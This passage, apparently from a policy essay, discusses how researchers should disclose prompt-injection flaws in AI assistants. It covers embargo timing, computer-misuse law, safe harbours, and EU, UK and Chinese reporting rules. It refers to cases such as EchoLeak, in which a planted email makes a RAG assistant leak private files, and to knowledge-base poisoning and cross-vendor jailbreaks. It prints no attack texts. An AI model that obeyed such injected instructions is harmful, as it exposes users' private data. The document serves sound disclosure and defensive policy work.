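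Vendors often gain by staying silent about flaws. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire later distinguished a company's security motive from its competitive motive. If disclosure would make customers safer but cost the company sales, the company may disclose less than would be best for everyone. In his 2001 draft, Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than was socially best. This applies to office assistants, because a customer that keeps all its mail and files with one supplier can't easily move to another, even if it learns that the supplier's assistant has leaked data.

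These interests can bias every estimate in the worked example. A firm that wants to publish has a motive to believe that attackers probably know of the flaw already and that publicity will get it fixed in a day, while a vendor that wants silence has a motive to believe that nobody else knows and that its own fix is nearly ready. Either can reach the answer it prefers without lying. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers not to use ethical frameworks to justify a decision they have already made, and the same warning applies to calculations.

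A researcher can reduce the problem by writing down the estimates, and the reasons for them, before setting a publication date. A coordinator with no product to sell, such as CERT/CC, can then review them. The researcher's report should give the dates of the main exchanges with the vendor and say what the researcher's employer sells, so readers can judge the timing.

### Three common situations

Suppose the vendor of a hosted assistant has reproduced the flaw, repaired part of it, and on day 90 asks for another 30 days. At the rates in the example, waiting would allow 3 attacks. Publishing would do less harm only if the vendor then finished the repair within 0.6 days, about 14 hours. The researcher should wait, as Aim did with EchoLeak, but get a new date and some evidence of progress. The agreement should also allow an earlier warning if attackers start using the flaw, because secrecy then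 protects fewer people and customers need to know what to switch off.

Once the web bug is fixed, the researcher can publish its full details after warning any other vendor known to have it. The write-up should also let customers check whether the bug harmed them during the embargo, when they didn't know they were at risk.

A vendor that rejects the report is harder to deal with, since it may never fix the flaw. At the rates in the example, there would be about 37 attacks in another year of silence. With full publication, there would be 1,825 in a year if the vendor still did nothing, customers changed nothing and attackers didn't lose interest. Publication might instead persuade the vendor to fix the flaw within 2 days, after 10 attacks. But if those were the only two possible outcomes of publication, the researcher would have to be about 98.5% sure of the quick fix for full publication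 to cause fewer attacks on average than silence.

Publication is much easier to justify if the researcher reveals less. A notice that raised attacks only to 0.2 a day would need about a 50% chance of prompting the same quick fix. The researcher should therefore first send the vendor clearer evidence of harm and ask a coordinator to help. If that fails, they can publish the effect, the failed component and any setting that customers can change, but withhold the attack text. They can add detail later if the vendor still refuses to act and customers have had time to protect themselves. Slack patched its assistant the day after calling PromptArmor's evidence insufficient, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the vendor will ignore publicity. A vendor that calls the behaviour intended has a weak argument for secrecy, because it is asking the researcher to conceal how its product is meant to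 work.

Telling the vendor first can occasionally be the wrong choice. Kohno and colleagues describe a company that would ignore a private report and go to court to stop the researchers from publishing, which would leave users with neither a fix nor a warning. In another version, the company would sue but also start work on a patch at once, so telling it would at least protect its users. Researchers often can't know in advance which kind of company they face, and its past treatment of other researchers may be the best evidence.

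Some attack methods, such as knowledge-base poisoning, work on many products and have no complete fix, so the researcher can't tie publication to a repair. They can still give vendors a fixed period to take partial measures, such as restricting who can add documents. After that, it makes sense to publish the method, how often it worked and under what conditions, but not attack texts written for a particular live product.

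How much of the method to publish depends on what it adds to public knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that raising the alarm is redundant if defenders already know about the danger. Vendors have known about indirect prompt injection since 2023, so another paper that only demonstrates it helps them little. A tool that makes the attack easier or more reliable would help attackers, and its developers would need a better reason to release it than raising awareness of the problem. Nasr and colleagues had such a reason, because their attacks showed that defences others might have relied on didn't work.

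## Law and public policy

Aim's researchers could test Microsoft 365 Copilot only on computers that belonged to Microsoft. Most countries criminalise unauthorised access to someone else's computer, and many laws make no clear exception for people who intend to report what they find. Researchers who fear prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of an account may avoid testing live products or may keep their findings to themselves. Vendors have legal duties too, but most begin only after attackers have used a flaw, and a report to the authorities doesn't necessarily reach the public.

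### Testing a live product

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a planted email can make a RAG assistant leak private files. If the assistant is a self-hosted open-source tool, she can install it on her own laptop, fill it with invented emails and attack it there. She owns the laptop, so nobody can accuse her of accessing it without permission. Open-source licences generally allow such testing, and she doesn't need an account that a vendor could close.

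When a researcher tests a hosted assistant, every test runs on the vendor's computers, and her right to use them depends on the terms she accepted when she opened an account. The vendor could close the account, sue her or go to the police. An attack like EchoLeak also passes through other services, such as the one in Teams, which her permission may not cover. If another customer's data comes out, that customer may have a claim against her whatever the vendor has agreed to. She could avoid most of these legal risks by building a laboratory copy, but it would lack the vendor's filters, so she would learn less about the product people use.

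In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. Companies can also sue under it if they have lost at least $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating the incident. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

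Prompt injection is hard to fit into this scheme. The researcher sends an email or types into a chat window, as any user may, and the assistant fetches the file. Courts might disagree about whether she used permitted access for an unwelcome purpose or used a trick to gain access she had no right to.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify. The department also said that breaking a website's ordinary terms of use should not by itself lead to charges.

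This policy gives researchers less protection than a law would. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it. It also covers only security research. A researcher who plants a false document to see whether an assistant repeats it might have trouble proving that she was testing for a security flaw, especially if the vendor calls the result a hallucination.

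Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids people to break technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Library of Congress grants three-year exemptions. Its exemption for good-faith security research covers devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired, and other people's computers if the owner or operator agrees. A researcher can therefore rely on the exemption to test her own copy of a RAG tool without asking permission, but she needs the vendor's permission to test a hosted assistant.

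In October 2024 the Library of Congress refused a separate exemption for researchers who test generative AI for problems such as bias. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Library, found that the obstacles these researchers described came from companies' control over their own services, so an exemption from section 1201 would not help. The refusal did not make the research illegal, and an ordinary prompt injection may not break a technical lock. But it left researchers seeking legal protection dependent on the vendors' terms.

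A provider's terms of use can forbid security testing. OpenAI's terms, for example, have barred customers from bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations", which a researcher may have to do to find out whether they work. Breaking a contract isn't normally a crime, but a researcher who loses her account halfway through a study may be unable to finish it.

### The UK's proposed defence

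The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence and has no defence for good-faith research. According to Computer Weekly, Parliament passed it partly in response to a technology journalist's hack of BT's systems. CyberUp, which campaigns to change the Act, argued in a January 2026 submission to Parliament that it effectively criminalises much of vulnerability researchers' work and could lead regulated companies to hire people abroad instead.

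The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share flaws, if they meet certain safeguards. MPs and peers had already proposed similar changes during debates on other bills. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records that in February 2026 the opposition asked for a review of whether a defence was needed, to take place within a year of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becoming law. CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* reports that MPs withdrew that proposal and a related one after ministers gave assurances about the government's plans. In May, the King's Speech promised to update the Act through a National Security Bill.

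The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people the government had briefed, that the planned legal defence for security researchers would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. They would also have to be British, do the work personally and hold an accreditation that only about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry have.

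The proposed defence would do almost nothing for research on RAG products, because sending an assistant a planted email isn't scanning. A researcher who had to stop at the first sign of a flaw also couldn't give vendors the proof they ask for. Microsoft took Rehberger's Copilot findings seriously only after he had demonstrated a complete attack, and by then he would have lost the defence's protection. The rule that researchers must work personally is also a problem, because checking an unreliable attack can take hundreds of tries, which researchers usually automate. According to The Record, the proposals don't address tests carried out by AI agents.

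The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. In July, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the National Security Bill as forthcoming. (The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which became law that month, covers hostile activity on behalf of foreign states and seems to be a different bill.) British researchers therefore appear to have no more protection at the end of 2026 than they had in 1990.

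### Safe harbours

Vendors can permit security testing of their products without waiting for the law to change. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers who test a product in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical safe harbour, it also agrees not to close those researchers' accounts for the testing. Researchers need this second protection because companies look for abuse partly automatically, and a prompt injection test looks much like an attack.

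Longpre and colleagues examined seven AI companies and found that their legal protections for researchers were partial or missing. Some protected people who looked for conventional security flaws but not people who tested how a model behaves. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Cohere made an exception to its terms for adversarial testing but did not explicitly promise not to sue.

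*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes safe harbours part of a wider plan. Researchers would follow shared rules of conduct and use a standard report. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them. A coordinating body would pass each report to every affected company. *FLARE-AI*, which has several of the same authors, supplies the report form and part of the routing, but not the legal protection.

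In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, introduced a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action, to waive terms of service that would forbid the testing, and to support the researcher if someone else makes a claim. The promise to treat testing as authorised is the most valuable, because the American and British computer misuse offences both require a lack of authorisation. But the safe harbour covers only research on the systems of companies that adopt it, and many AI vendors don't even have a way to report a flaw.

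A company that builds an assistant on another company's model can waive its own legal claims against a researcher, but not those of the model's supplier or of a customer whose letters appear in an answer. When Qi and colleagues extracted text from customised GPTs, a promise from OpenAI not to sue would not have bound the people who had built those GPTs. A researcher who tests a product with several suppliers may therefore need several such promises, and may not know who all the suppliers are.

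Critics of a broad legal defence object that criminals could claim it too. A thief caught breaking into an assistant could say he was about to report the flaw. According to The Record, the British government is understood to share this concern.

Supporters reply that a safe harbour depends on what people do. Someone who copies a thousand emails, sells them or demands money has broken its conditions and can still go to prison. Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, companies wouldn't have to accept everyone who claims to be a researcher, since they could still act against people who broke the rules. Industry groups told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws than the UK, and that none has reported difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals. These groups want the law changed, but their claim is relevant evidence, and there is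 little evidence on the other side to support the British plan to protect only accredited people. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that tying protection to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbour. A court can look at everything a person did, but a vendor has to decide within minutes whether to block an account that is extracting private text from its product. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, so that a vendor would know which accounts to leave alone. This is workable for an established team but would do less for a hobbyist who finds a flaw by accident. Vendors could also block first and then offer a quick appeal, which protects customers but interrupts some honest research.

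### What vendors must report in Europe

A reporting duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Companies that sell hardware or software in the EU must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

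The report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The first CSIRT then shares it with its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale. It can delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances, and the Commission adopted rules on such delays in December 2025.

A researcher's report doesn't by itself trigger the Act's reporting deadline. Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. According to TechTarget, the duty doesn't cover flaws patched before anyone exploits them. If the Act had applied in 2025, Aim's private report of EchoLeak would not have required Microsoft to tell the authorities, because neither company knew of an attack.

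A vendor's duty to report therefore depends on what it notices. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a customer's complaint or a news report can make a vendor aware of an attack, and that the duty continues after the vendor stops supporting a product. But vendors don't have to search their past products for attacks, so a vendor that keeps poor records could go years without having anything to report.

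Article 14 of the Act separately requires the manufacturer to inform users affected by an exploited flaw and, where necessary, to explain how they can protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRTs can inform users themselves. The notice doesn't need to contain a working attack, so the manufacturer could name the feature to switch off without disclosing the wording of the malicious email.

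The Act will do more to limit quiet fixes from 11 December 2027, when its main requirements take effect. Vendors will then have to publish information about the flaws they have fixed once an update is available. They may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update if they think the risks of publishing sooner outweigh the benefits. Someone who had pinned an old version of a GitHub agent, the situation Guan described, could then learn of the danger from a notice. A vendor may not have to publish a notice about a prompt injection, however, if it does not accept that the injection is a vulnerability.

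The Act covers hosted products only in part. Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* lists "remote data processing solutions" among the products covered. The Act uses this term for processing that the manufacturer designed or commissioned and that the product needs for at least one of its functions. If a mobile app sends each question to the vendor's servers, the Act would probably cover those servers too. An assistant that people use only through a website is more likely to count as a service, and the main EU law for cloud services is the NIS2 Directive. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs both in the browser and inside installed programs such as Outlook, so it isn't obvious how the Act applies to it.

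Self-hosted tools fit the Act better, although open-source projects complicate this too. A company that sells such a tool is a manufacturer. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software without selling it are "stewards" and have lighter duties. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says that manufacturers must report now and that stewards will use the platform "once applicable", so the stewards' duty to report seems not to have begun.

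The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers and other important organisations to report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. An unexploited flaw isn't an incident, so this requirement would not have applied to EchoLeak. NIS2 also requires each member state to name a CSIRT to coordinate disclosure, which can act as a trusted go-between for researchers and vendors, help them agree on a timetable and accept anonymous reports. This could help a researcher whose attack works on several vendors' assistants. The directive only encourages governments to protect researchers from prosecution, so protection varies by country.

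Belgium offers one of the clearest protections. Since 2023, Belgian law has allowed people to look for security flaws without the owner's permission if they have no fraudulent purpose, do no more than is necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish without the centre's consent. Researchers gain legal safety but give up the threat of publication, which Schneier considered essential, because they need the centre's consent even when the vendor is slow to act.

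Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants, to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An assistant that looks up delivery dates wouldn't qualify as high-risk, but one that reads CVs could, and an applicant might hide instructions in a CV. The duty has little practical effect so far, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

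The UK is extending its reporting rules through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the bill would make more technology providers tell customers about significant incidents, and that the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to it on 24 November. It isn't clear whether the bill covers AI assistants. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes language models and chatbots.

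In October the government added a power to gather information about incidents involving AI. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, Miller writes that the power applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that the minister could not immediately give MPs an example. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but he is right that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Near misses include flaws like EchoLeak, which a researcher found and nobody is known to have used.

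### China's rules compared

Under Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021, the vendor of a network product must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if no one has exploited it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix unless they have assessed the need with the vendor and gone through the authorities. They may not release tools made for exploiting flaws, and they must publish a fix or precautions along with any details.

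The rules also forbid disclosing an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor. A researcher in China who found that one attack worked on five companies' assistants could tell each company but couldn't ask CERT/CC to coordinate disclosure. Another clause bans publishing details of flaws in systems in operation, which could cover a hosted assistant.

Supporters could say that these rules protect users until a fix is available. Critics could object that they give the state an early supply of working attacks. In *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how the ministry's system passes reports to bodies connected with China's intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by Chinese groups using previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but Microsoft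 could not show that any particular attack began with a mandatory report.

In an open letter in October 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned that the EU's plan to have unfixed flaws reported to governments within 24 hours would create a collection that spies and criminals would want to steal. As a rough estimate, if 27 national teams and ENISA each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. The danger is smaller than in China's system because the EU's duty applies only to flaws that attackers already have, and the early reports can be general, with the detailed description left until a fix exists.

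The table compares what several sets of rules require while a flaw is still unfixed, and what each seems to assume.

| Rules | Who must learn of the flaw | Limits on the researcher | Apparent assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy | Nobody | Must avoid harm and aim to improve security | Good-faith research does more good than harm |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A CSIRT, ENISA and affected users, once attackers have used it | None on publication | A warning is worth the risk once attacks have begun |
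| Belgian protection for researchers | The owner and the national centre | No publication without the centre's consent | Officials judge the timing better than researchers do |
| UK proposal, as reported in May 2026 | Not reported | Must stop on finding a flaw | Wider permission would shield criminals |
| China's 2021 rules | The ministry, within two days | No publication before a fix, with narrow exceptions, and no attack tools | Early publication arms attackers, and the state can safely know first |

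If the Chinese rules had applied to Microsoft and Aim in January 2025, the public would have learned of EchoLeak at about the same time, since Aim chose to wait for the repair, but the ministry would have known about five months earlier. The rules would have made a bigger difference in the Slack AI case, because PromptArmor published while Slack still denied that there was anything to fix. Under a ban on publishing before a fix, a vendor that rejects a report can keep it from the public indefinitely unless the authorities step in.

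### Official guidance

Government advice on AI flaws mostly applies existing coordinated disclosure practice. In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA, with partners in other countries, issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines advise developers to give security researchers consent to look for and report flaws, and to publish bulletins with complete CVE information when the wider community needs to know. The advice is not binding, so a vendor that fixes a flaw without telling users faces no penalty for ignoring it.

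CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) asks companies to voluntarily share information about AI incidents and flaws with the agency, and explains what to include and how to mark material that others should not pass on. CISA also keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. In May 2025 it added a Langflow flaw that predates the one attackers exploited within a day in 2026. A company running Langflow could see the warning in the catalogue, whereas a report to an EU CSIRT doesn't automatically become public.

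*From bugs to bypasses* (2025), published by the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute, considers how far these customs apply to AI safeguards. It describes programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around those safeguards as a useful addition, provided that the developer has good security of its own and enough staff to deal with the reports.

CERT/CC has already coordinated the disclosure of an AI weakness that affected several companies. In April 2025 it published a note describing, in general terms, two jailbreaks that worked on assistants from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Although a jailbreak isn't an indirect prompt injection, a researcher with an attack on several vendors' RAG products could also ask CERT/CC to coordinate disclosure. None of this guidance sets a separate waiting period for flaws that have no complete fix, so she would still have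 to start from the 45 or 90 days that researchers use for ordinary software.
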